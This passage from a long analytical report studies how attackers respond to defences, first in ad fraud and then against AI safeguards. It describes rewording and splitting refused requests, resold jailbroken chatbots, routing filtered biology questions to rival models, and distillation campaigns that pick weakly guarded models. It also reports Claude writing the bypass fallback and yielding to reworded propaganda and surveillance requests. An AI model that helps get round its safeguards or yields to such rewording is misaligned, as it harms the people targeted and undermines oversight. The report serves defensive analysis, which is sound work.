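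Sergey Ovsyannikov, who led a second scheme called 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), also worked on Methbot. The same office's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud* says that he helped program Methbot's servers to imitate human behaviour and evade fraud-detection software. From December 2015 he also ran 3ve with Yevgeniy Timchenko and Aleksandr Isaev. The two schemes overlapped for a year, so 3ve did not begin as a replacement for Methbot. Ovsyannikov could use the same expertise in both, much as a toolmaker can sell one evasion method to several buyers.

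The 3ve scheme used more than 1.7 million infected computers, which loaded ads in hidden browsers on imitation web pages. Ovsyannikov kept lists of more than 86,000 pages to imitate. His group also built a system to check whether security companies had flagged any of its infected computers for fraud. A flagged computer was worth little, but the scheme could continue with the others. Companies paid more than $29 million for ads that no person saw, or about $17 for each infected computer over nearly three years.

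In 2022 Switzerland transferred the contents of 3ve's accounts to the US government. The prosecutors' *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* gives the amount as $15.1 million, all of it proceeds of the fraud. So the group still had about half of what advertisers had paid, after its expenses and whatever its members had already spent. Its margin was far wider than the pharmacy programmes', and its expenses could have doubled and still left it roughly breaking even. A defence that added a few percent to its costs would not have made it stop.

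### Does a large payoff predict a large investment?

The daily figures below are what advertisers lost. Those for Methbot and 3ve are averages over each scheme's life.

| Scheme | Lost per day | Source of the figure | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess, late 2013 | $100,000 | Academic estimate from one ad network | Over 800,000 active infected computers |
| 3ve, 2015–2018 | $28,000 | Prosecutors' total of over $29 million | 1.7 million infected computers |
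| Methbot, 2014–2016 | $8,500 | Prosecutors' total of over $7 million | 2,000 rented servers |

Payoff alone does not explain how much these operators invested. ZeroAccess's operators had the most to regain, even if the estimate is several times too high, but they let the network shrink and stopped using its most sophisticated program. Zhukov, who had the smallest income of the three, paid for servers, addresses and a team of programmers.

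The difference fits the investment rule better than it fits a simple comparison of payoffs. Zhukov's methods worked for 27 months, which gave him a long time to recover what he spent. ZeroAccess's replacement servers lasted less than a day, so its operators had good reason to expect the next set to fail quickly too, and each attempt gave the police new evidence. But nobody knows what other work was available to either group, so the comparison leaves out g0. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of payoff from everything else. All three became public because someone caught the fraudsters, and there is no record of those who considered the cost of imitating human viewers and decided against it.

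In these cases, the money explains why people kept entering the business, but an analyst could not predict from the payoff alone whether a particular group would rebuild after a defence appeared. The analyst also needed to know how long the rebuilt version was likely to last.

### What the arrests changed

White Ops exposed Methbot in December 2016, and the scheme ended that month. Ovsyannikov, who had helped build it, kept running 3ve for another 22 months, so the exposure evidently did not deter him.

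Police in Malaysia arrested him in October 2018. The prosecutors' *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* describes how the FBI and private companies then shut down the equipment. The FBI took control of 31 web domains and searched 89 servers at 11 hosting companies. Eight of the domains belonged to a separate ad-fraud scheme that the FBI discovered during the investigation. Police arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria and Timchenko in Estonia that November.

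It matters whether a takedown removes an operation's leader, servers and money together. After the December 2013 operation, ZeroAccess's operators were still free and could still send instructions to their infected computers, and they restarted the fraud twice. 3ve lost its leader, its servers and its savings. The prosecutors' press releases mention no attempt to restart it, although they would not necessarily have recorded a small one.

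Authorities arrested three of the eight people charged. The other five, four of them charged over Methbot, were still at large in November 2018, and Isaev was still at large in May 2022. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in 2019, facing maximum sentences of 42 and 40 years, and the court later sentenced both.

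All three men were arrested outside their own countries. For people in their position, p depended more on where they lived and travelled than on how well an ad network could detect fraud. The punishment also came too late to affect Methbot, which had been closed for almost two years when police arrested Zhukov. His arrest may have discouraged other schemes, but no study has measured whether it did.

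### Checking the seller

Methbot and 3ve both claimed to sell ad space on websites that belonged to other people. In 2017 IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, introduced a simple check on such claims. A website publishes a file called ads.txt, which lists the companies that may sell its ad space. A buyer offered space on a newspaper's site can look at the newspaper's file and refuse if the seller isn't listed.

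Muhammad Ahmad Bashir and colleagues tracked the standard for 15 months in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019). Among the 100,000 most popular websites, more than 60 percent of those that sold ads through automated auctions had adopted it. Buyers generally seemed to respect the lists, but the researchers saw major ad exchanges buying space from sellers who were not on them. The study measured whether companies followed the standard, which is easier to observe than fraudsters' losses. 3ve was still running more than a year after ads.txt appeared, so the standard did not immediately end schemes that relied on false names.

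An ads.txt file also contains no information about a site's audience. A fraudster who can no longer pretend to be a newspaper can open a real website, list a real seller and send fake visitors to the site. Advertisers will usually pay less for space on an unknown games site than on *The New York Times*, so the check lowers the fraudster's income per view. Someone with millions of infected devices can make up for the lower price by generating more views, much as a spammer responded to a filter by sending more messages.

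BADBOX 2.0 followed this pattern. In July 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people, whom it believed to be in China, in federal court in New York. Google's complaint describes a botnet of more than 10 million devices, such as cheap television boxes and tablets, that ran a version of Android without Google's security protections. Many were infected before their owners bought them. Among other frauds, the devices opened hidden browsers and visited the group's own games websites, where it sold ad space. The group also sold access to the devices' home internet connections, so it had a second source of income if ad networks blocked its traffic.

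The group had already recovered from one setback in December 2024, when German authorities cut off about 30,000 devices infected with the original BADBOX malware. That was a tiny fraction of the number in Google's complaint, and the German action did not affect the factories and shops that supplied infected devices. Google's lawsuit is unusual because Google sells the advertising that the group was exploiting and could have earned commission on the fake views. But Google has more reason to act than a middleman that advertisers have never heard of, because its customers can take their advertising elsewhere.

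Estimates of an operation's size still need care. In March 2025 HUMAN, the new name of White Ops, estimated that BADBOX 2.0 had infected more than one million devices, a tenth of Google's figure four months later. In September 2025 HUMAN described SlopAds, a group of 224 Android apps that had over 38 million downloads and generated up to 2.3 billion ad requests a day. Those requests are offers of ad space, and advertisers may have bought only a small share of them. White Ops got its Methbot estimate wrong by treating capacity as income, and nobody has published a figure for SlopAds based on payments.

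## Model refusals: rewording, specialist chatbots and open models

Spammers had to get into particular inboxes, and ad fraudsters had to satisfy the companies that paid them. Someone refused by ChatGPT or Claude usually wants text or code, which is much easier to get elsewhere. They can drop the request, disguise its purpose, split up the work, buy a chatbot marketed to criminals or run an open-weight model. These options run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, although an attacker who already owns a suitable computer may find a small open model cheaper than a chatbot subscription.

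Many criminals never face this choice, because most of what they ask for looks harmless. In June 2025 OpenAI described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that offered people high pay for tasks such as liking social media posts and then charged them fees. The scammers mainly used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese and their victims' languages. In October OpenAI reported that most scammers' requests were simple tasks of this kind. A model could not refuse them without also refusing many honest users. Some scammers barely hid what they were doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mentions one who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

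### Requests that go away

Some misuse actors seem to give up after a refusal. In June 2025 OpenAI described a group, probably Chinese, that asked about tools for attacking computer networks and got only general explanations. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. Neither account mentions another attempt.

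A user who stops sending requests after a refusal may still go ahead with the plan. In mid-October 2025, the person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The user already had six lines of attack in mind, including fake complaints from foreign residents and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered five topics, similar to those in the original plan, and listed hashtags that OpenAI then found on X and other sites.

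The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. According to the user's reports, 300 people in one province worked on operations of this kind. They could presumably finish a plan that was already mostly written, so ChatGPT's help was worth little to them. Social media companies seem to have caused the campaign more trouble. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, and the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had no more than four views each.

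If the user had asked someone else to edit the report, OpenAI would have recorded a refusal and nothing after it. Nobody knows how many of the other cases where the record stops at a refusal ended the same way.

### Changing the wording

Many people who stay with the same model after a refusal ask for something slightly different. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce daily propaganda for a local radio station. The operator worked for an influence group that had grown out of the Wagner mercenary company. The operator's most dangerous request was for Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to presenting the material as coming from anonymous sources.

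The refusal may have protected the people concerned if the new version left out their names, but it protected them much less if the new version kept the names and only changed who was supposed to be accusing them. Anthropic does not say which happened. The propaganda continued until Anthropic removed the account. The same operator also had Claude score the station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed this out, the operator gave the political criteria neutral labels and kept using them.

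Other operators also got past refusals. A company in Istanbul was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia, and when Claude refused parts of the work, its staff negotiated milder wording and carried on. Claude also refused to produce a weekly report for a user connected with China's police, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean close monitoring or coercive questioning.

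In the investment rule, C is close to zero for rewording a request, and the new wording has to work only once. Repeated attempts give the provider more evidence, but that won't worry someone who doesn't expect a ban to matter. So a refusal alone will rarely stop someone who has a specific task and can make it sound innocent.

Some tasks are harder to describe innocently than others, and refusals seem to work best where the harm is visible in the answer itself. A propagandist who wants an article criticising France can leave out who is paying for it, and the article will be just as useful. But an accusation that a named person is a militant is harmful whatever reason the user gives. When an operator serving Chinese state interests was trying to recruit informants in Syria, Claude helped with much of the operation but declined to help with covert interrogation.

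### Splitting up the work

A user can also break a forbidden task into parts that look ordinary. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT had refused. The developer instead asked for smaller pieces of code with legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages, but was less consistent when the user spread the work over many small requests. A refusal rate measured on openly malicious requests will therefore overstate the protection against users who have learned to split them up.

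Splitting a task into parts takes more skill than rewording a request. The user has to know what the parts are and how to fit them together. OpenAI noted that many of the Russian-speaking developer's questions required deep knowledge of Windows. A beginner who asks for a finished program and is refused may not know what to ask for next. The people most able to divide a task are also the closest to being able to do it without AI. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given this developer any ability that public sources could not have provided.

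Dividing the work can expose an attacker too. In June 2025, OpenAI described another Russian-speaking developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement to a piece of malware. OpenAI's monitoring still connected the accounts. The developer had pasted code and error messages into ChatGPT, which gave investigators a detailed view of the malware and the servers that controlled it.

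Attackers also split work among models from different companies, and OpenAI saw this more often during 2025. One Chinese-language group used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware while looking into what it could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian propaganda operation had ChatGPT write instructions for another company's video generator. The February report describes a user, probably in Russia, who had ChatGPT write instructions for generating images with Google's Gemini.

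We can learn little about refusals from most of these examples. People who make propaganda use a video generator because they need videos, just as an advertising agency does. A platform for biologists is a clearer example of a response to refusals, because it automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. An analyst who counted every use of a second model as evasion would greatly overestimate how often refusals lead people to use another model.

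### Chatbots for criminals

In 2023 sellers on underground forums began advertising chatbots that would answer anything. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings from nine markets and forums and found 14 such services. They bought seven, got two more as free samples, and tried to identify the model each of the nine used. The table shows ten of the services.

| Service | Price in 2023 | What the researchers found |
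|---|---|---|
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Paid, but never received access |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Paid, but never received access |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Paid, but never received access |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Network traffic that named GPT-3.5 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model |
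| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | A version of Meta's Llama 2 without restrictions |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Its own claim to use an older OpenAI model |

Every model that the researchers could identify already existed. Some sellers had connected a website to a commercial model and added instructions meant to stop it from refusing. Others used an open-weight model that someone else had released without restrictions. Adding instructions to an existing model was much more common than retraining one. The sellers mostly resold access to existing models, adding a brand, a payment page and sometimes a workaround.

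Lin and colleagues traced more than $28,000 in payments to WormGPT over two months, enough for about 230 monthly subscriptions at €109 (roughly $120) each. The researchers received nothing for their own payment, and other customers complained on forums of the same treatment. Some of the income may therefore have come from defrauding other criminals, which doesn't require defeating a safeguard, so the total doesn't prove that evasion pays a toolmaker well.

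Sellers who did deliver could easily meet the toolmaker's condition because C was so low. A seller with thirty customers at $90 a month would take in $2,700, which would probably pay for a simple website and access to a model, but would not pay for training a competitive model. Low costs also let other sellers enter, which may explain why some charged a few dollars for what others priced at over $100 a month.

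More recent evidence suggests that these services never became very important. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. New chatbots advertised as jailbroken models kept appearing on most major forums until late 2024, but most of the adoption the researchers found was of mainstream products. They concluded that other accounts had overstated the role of criminal chatbots in teaching people to hack.

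The forum posts also suggest that a beginner's next-best option after a refusal is often a script that predates ChatGPT. Cybercriminals already had a large stock of ready-made scripts and services, and people with little skill found these more useful than asking an AI to write code. Newcomers also wanted company and a reputation, which a chatbot could not give them. Skilled users got more out of AI, mostly for routine programming that they would otherwise have looked up. For a beginner, a criminal chatbot is worth its subscription only if it is better than the ready-made scripts.

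Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm, along with competition among criminals for the same opportunities. This is some evidence that people exit, since someone who gives up on a scheme may complain about it on a forum even if no provider can see the decision. The study covered the ordinary criminal underground but not governments or serious organised crime.

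### Running an open-weight model

Most open-weight models have some refusal training, but other people publish versions without it. An attacker who uses one of these versions needs a computer to run it and someone to set it up, and may get worse answers.

Government-linked users have been willing to use open models. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that hackers linked to China had asked ChatGPT for help installing DeepSeek and other software on their own machines. The law enforcement user behind the Takaichi request claimed that teams in the same province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, for their influence work. OpenAI could not confirm this.

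People who have a local model often keep using a commercial one. A consultant, probably in Mali, used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models inside the service's network. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work but not the system already in use. A Chinese defence researcher ran a private model alongside Claude while building software for planning attacks on air defences.

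In both cases the user seems to have wanted Claude for the difficult engineering and a local model for work that had to stay private or keep running. The gain from evading a safeguard, g1 − g0, can therefore differ between tasks in the same operation. For example, an open-weight model may be a good substitute for Claude when writing routine reports but not when designing the system that produces them.

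The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026 suggest that some actors who could switch to an open model will not. The first produced comments blaming American data centres for higher electricity bills, and the second attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators had to disguise their location to use it. Chinese open-weight models were available, and OpenAI had earlier reported that Chinese influence operations favoured them. The operators used an American model anyway, and OpenAI wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice".

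One possible explanation is that ChatGPT gave them most of what they wanted. It wrote the comments about electricity prices, drew the cartoons and edited the staff's work reports. It refused to produce the attacks on Li Ying, and when someone asked for a system to monitor "key persons" online, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. People who only occasionally get a refusal have little reason to change their whole way of working.

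The operators may also have valued fluent English or been used to ChatGPT. A private company with provincial government clients probably ran the first campaign. If those clients paid by the post, the staff would have wanted the most convenient tool, even though hardly anyone read the posts. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. Operators who stayed because refusals were rare might leave if OpenAI made them common, while those who stayed for the quality of the English might put more effort into rewording.

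### Are the remaining attackers more dangerous?

If refusals mainly discourage people with little skill or commitment, the attackers who remain should be more dangerous on average. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, appears to fit this idea. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second.

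More attackers did seem to have moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Requests for help with finding user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, and requests involving automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Requests for help with developing malware and other tools fell by 12 percent, and those for help with phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The typical account used Claude for 16 attack techniques in each half of the year, so attackers were not using it for a wider range of tasks.

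Better detection could produce the same pattern. If Anthropic became quicker to notice people working inside a victim's network, it would ban more of them even if their number had not changed. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. The scoring could also have raised the share, because a more capable model can contribute more to an attack by someone with the same skills and aims as before.

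Another difficulty is that the 832 accounts were only some of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, and the researchers picked them because they had enough detail to classify what each user had done. Someone who asked for malware, met a refusal and left would have provided very little detail. If investigators kept fuller records of serious cases later in the year, more of those cases would have qualified for the study.

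The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher would also have risen from 33.5 to 56.1 percent if the number of those accounts had stayed the same and the number of low-risk accounts had fallen by 61 percent. Low-risk users might have given up, moved to an open model or learned to make requests that Anthropic did not notice. Guru and colleagues say that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, so a fall that large is unlikely to explain the whole change.

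The rise would be much better evidence that attackers had changed if it remained after Anthropic applied the same detection rules and the same test for inclusion to both halves of the year. To connect that change to refusals, Anthropic would also need to track what users did after each refusal, including the many who made a single request and never came back.

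## Content filters: biology research and model copying

Rewording a request often gets past a refusal because the model takes the user's stated purpose into account. Rewording works less well against a content filter, which can block dangerous instructions in the answer whatever reason the user gives for wanting them. Hiding the instructions from the filter takes the kind of skilled work that Anthropic's testers spent 1,700 hours on.

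Providers can be this strict only on a few subjects. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would make a model much less useful to doctors, so providers aim filters at narrow areas where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as biological weapons. An attacker can therefore keep using the model for most tasks and look elsewhere only for the blocked part. The filters also block scientists who have legitimate reasons to ask about these subjects.

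### Sending blocked questions to a competitor

In May 2026 a filter stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which can cause fever and severe pain for weeks or months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. They appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute.

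Anthropic described this case in September along with four other biology investigations. All five involved dual-use research, whose results could help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. None was a proven weapons project, and Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

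Anthropic's investigators linked the application to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers knew that the filters bothered these customers. They built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that hid the platform's location. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks the developers were using new accounts under new identities. They also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and they tested each new version to make sure no sensitive questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes because the developers presented them as a fix for excessive refusals.

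The developers adapted to the ban but responded to the filter with displacement, sending blocked requests to a competitor's model. Without accounts, their customers would have lost Claude for all their work, and replacing the accounts took only days. The filter blocked only a small part of that work, and another good model could probably draft a grant application nearly as well. In the investment rule, g1 − g0 was large for getting around the ban and small for defeating the filter, and defeating the filter would have required a far larger investment. The fallback could also last a long time because Anthropic cannot block requests that go to another company, though the competitor could end it by adding a similar filter.

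The developers may have had another reason to keep sensitive questions away from Claude. A blocked request had prompted the investigation that led to the loss of their accounts, so they may have seen every blocked request as a risk. Anthropic does not say whether this was their motive. Either way, the platform should have had fewer blocked requests even though its customers kept asking the same questions.

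The chikungunya research also continued. Anthropic later found that Claude had helped to edit some of the written results, which emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions rather than gained them. This emphasis may have been accurate, or it may have been a way to make the work look safer. The filter blocked help with one application, but there is no evidence that it slowed the research.

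### Settling for an older model

Anthropic also found a researcher outside the United States who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher seemed to work at a credible institution but hid their location and identity. The project was at an early stage. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

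All the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 or, after Anthropic phased that out, to Claude Haiku 4.5. These were among the weakest models Anthropic offered, and their safeguards were less strict. Anthropic believes the researcher used them because of the filters on its stronger models. It judges that Claude mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis, and that a more capable model would have contributed substantially more.

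This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic does not describe the researcher trying a stronger model and getting blocked. The switch to Haiku 4.5 gives it some support, because the researcher picked another weak model with light safeguards when Sonnet 4 became unavailable. But Haiku 4.5 was also cheap, so price could explain the choice equally well. A record of blocked requests to a stronger model would be much better evidence.

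If Anthropic is right, the researcher's next-best option was another Anthropic product. Keeping an old model on sale gives people less reason to attack the filter on a new one, and the old model may be too weak to help them much. Withdrawing it would remove that help but also lower g0, making it more attractive to attack the filter or use a competitor's model. Anthropic can reasonably keep a model as limited as Haiku 4.5 on sale, but this trade will become harder to accept as stronger models become the old ones.

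### What filters cost legitimate research

In Anthropic's other three biology cases, the researchers hardly needed to evade the filter. One used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not block this because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. The other two were designing or modifying toxins, mostly with medical aims such as new painkillers. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so it let most of this work through.

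A broader filter would have stopped more of it, including the search for painkillers. Anthropic has moved in that direction with newer models such as Fable 5, which restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. The number of innocent requests that such a filter blocks depends heavily on how rare dangerous ones are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives a million biology requests a month and 100 of them would help a weapons project. A filter catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks half a percent of the rest:

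innocent requests blocked = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

That is more than 50 innocent requests for every dangerous one. Dangerous work seems uncommon even among the users Anthropic has most reason to distrust. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic does not report how many legitimate requests its filters block or what the blocked researchers do next. But the developers of the chikungunya platform thought academics' frustration was a problem worth solving. Every innocent researcher a filter blocks is a potential customer for a toolmaker who offers a workaround, and a customer with dangerous plans can then use the same tool. Reducing false alarms could therefore help both security and science. This platform's customers needed an intermediary anyway because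 of where they lived, so the case does not prove that false alarms alone would create such a market.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Approved researchers would face fewer false alarms, but independent scientists and people at little-known institutions might find it harder to qualify. Checking someone's employer also reveals little about their intentions. The bird flu researcher was affiliated with a credible institution, and the chikungunya applicants appeared to be civilians.

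### Copying a model through its answers

Some customers want to use a model's answers to train a competing model. In distillation, developers collect a "teacher" model's answers to many questions and train a "student" model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models because it costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Illicit distillation is the covert, large-scale collection of one company's model outputs to train another company's model.

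Anthropic published its first account of such campaigns in February 2026 and has since identified more campaigns by seven labs in China. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

An evasion method that lets a lab copy a model can be worth developing even if it works only briefly. A program that solves CAPTCHAs stops earning money when the puzzle changes, but a lab keeps the answers it has already collected. The method only has to work until the lab has enough of them. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

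The copied abilities still lose value as newer models appear. White House official Michael Kratsios argued that these abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That would matter most to a lab that relied on copying each new generation of models.

A filter for hacking questions can stop a lab from collecting a model's answers about hacking, but it is less effective at stopping the lab from copying the model's general reasoning. Anthropic found that a student model can gain dangerous biology or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student also does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

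### Zhipu gives up on Fable

Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM family of open-weight models. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. Its researchers wrote practice problems based on public records of software flaws and set out to collect a stronger model's solutions.

Zhipu employees first targeted Fable, but its cyber safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Anthropic then saw employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged their safeguards weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

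This is the clearest reported case of a safeguard making an attacker abandon one AI model for others. Anthropic says it knows why Zhipu moved, although it does not quote the employees. Zhipu had skilled engineers and plenty of computing power, so Fable's safeguards discouraged a serious attacker.

Zhipu had a lot to gain from better hacking skills, but it also had a good next-best option in the other company's model. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. Zhipu could therefore learn little from Opus 4.6 about those tasks, which fits Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 served mainly as a grader.

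It was also uncertain how long any method would keep working, because Anthropic was still strengthening its defences. If Anthropic's system passed Zhipu's blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Zhipu was already copying, the attack on Fable was producing answers that Zhipu could get without attacking Fable. Anthropic does not explain exactly how the safeguards degraded the results.

Some invented figures show how much Zhipu's decision could depend on the other company's safeguards. Suppose Fable's answers are worth $10 million to Zhipu, the other model's answers are worth $9 million, and a way past Fable's safeguards costs $3 million. Zhipu would be spending $3 million to gain an extra $1 million, so it switches to the other model. Now suppose the other company adds equally strong safeguards, and the best remaining model is worth only $4 million. Defeating Fable's safeguards would then gain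 Zhipu an extra $6 million for the same $3 million, so it has a reason to invest. If every leading company improved its safeguards, Zhipu would probably end up with less, but Anthropic should expect more determined attacks on Fable.

Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than 12,000 requests to find ways to extract Claude's reasoning, then used the successful approaches in a larger campaign. Those tests took little effort compared with the campaigns that Anthropic has measured. It counted over 3.4 million exchanges with Zhipu in 17 days, or about 200,000 a day, and at that rate 12,000 requests would take about an hour and a half. The lab could use a successful approach many times and keep everything it collected, so the search could be worthwhile even if the approach soon stopped working. The lab may also have had worse alternatives than Zhipu did, if other companies protected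 their models' reasoning equally well. But Anthropic does not say which Claude model this lab attacked, and that model's safeguards may have been weaker than Fable's.

### What Zhipu released

Zhipu still produced a model with strong hacking skills after leaving Fable. It announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed the public release of the model's weights, the files needed to run it, by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu wanted the time for testing and for strengthening safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

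Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but none worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also finds the model capable, ranking it first among open-weight models and level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

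Nobody knows whether GLM-5.3 would have been better if Zhipu had succeeded in copying Fable. AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best models, so the gap does not seem to have changed much. But the two estimates use different tests and could miss a modest effect.

GLM-5.3 also gives other attackers, such as hackers, less reason to spend money on defeating Claude's filters, because they now have a better open-weight model to use if Claude blocks them. Anthropic's safeguards may face fewer attacks as a result, even if more people are able to hack. GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it too large for an ordinary computer, but a well-funded group could rent the hardware.

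eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu credited all of the model's improvement to synthetic training environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic's account could still be true, because hacking problems built from public data are a kind of synthetic environment, and another company's model can grade the answers. The two accounts differ on whether American models' outputs contributed, and outsiders would need Zhipu's training records to find out how much they did.

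### Other accounts of the copying

Anthropic benefits from reporting that its newest model resists attack and a competitor's does not. It also cannot know whether Zhipu later returned to Fable through undetected accounts. Anthropic's claims are more credible because the same publication contains several embarrassing admissions, including that Claude helped write the biology platform's fallback and that some labs extracted Claude's reasoning.

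The US government supports part of the account. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accuse Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. That fits Anthropic's description of the models Zhipu turned to, and GPT-5.5 may be the competitor's model that Anthropic left unnamed. The Next Web doesn't mention any attempt to copy Fable or any decision to give up on it. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may rely partly on the same evidence.

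Other companies have reported similar copying but have not confirmed Zhipu's move. According to Just Security, Google found attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and said they had increased over the previous year. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused a different Chinese company, Moonshot, of wide-scale distillation. If Zhipu did switch to an OpenAI model, OpenAI's records could show whether Zhipu's requests increased just after it gave up on Fable.

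None of the six companies named in the advisory, including Zhipu, responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. This general denial does not address whether Zhipu tried to copy Fable.

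Fable may also have been less well protected against other kinds of copying. The Next Web refers to White House claims that Moonshot distilled Fable, while Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. If the White House is right, a filter that drove away a lab seeking hacking skills did not stop another from copying Fable's other abilities.

The advisory also recommends that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. A lab that didn't notice would keep paying for bad training data, whereas Zhipu noticed its poor results and left. But as The Next Web points out, an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way to know. A scientist in that position might use the altered answer, whereas an open refusal would let them appeal or try another model.

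## Misuse monitoring: banned accounts, stolen keys and resold access

A banned attacker loses the account for harmless uses too, which is why the developers of the biology platform replaced theirs within days. The effectiveness of monitoring depends largely on how much a replacement account costs.

### What a ban costs

A banned attacker has to get another account and loses working time in the meantime. The ban may also follow from a clue that leads the provider to the attacker's other accounts. Spread over everything the attacker did before the ban,

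cost per request = (a × (1 + k) + d) ÷ n

where

- a is the price of a replacement account;
- k is the number of other accounts the provider closes at the same time;
- d is the value of the work lost during the interruption;
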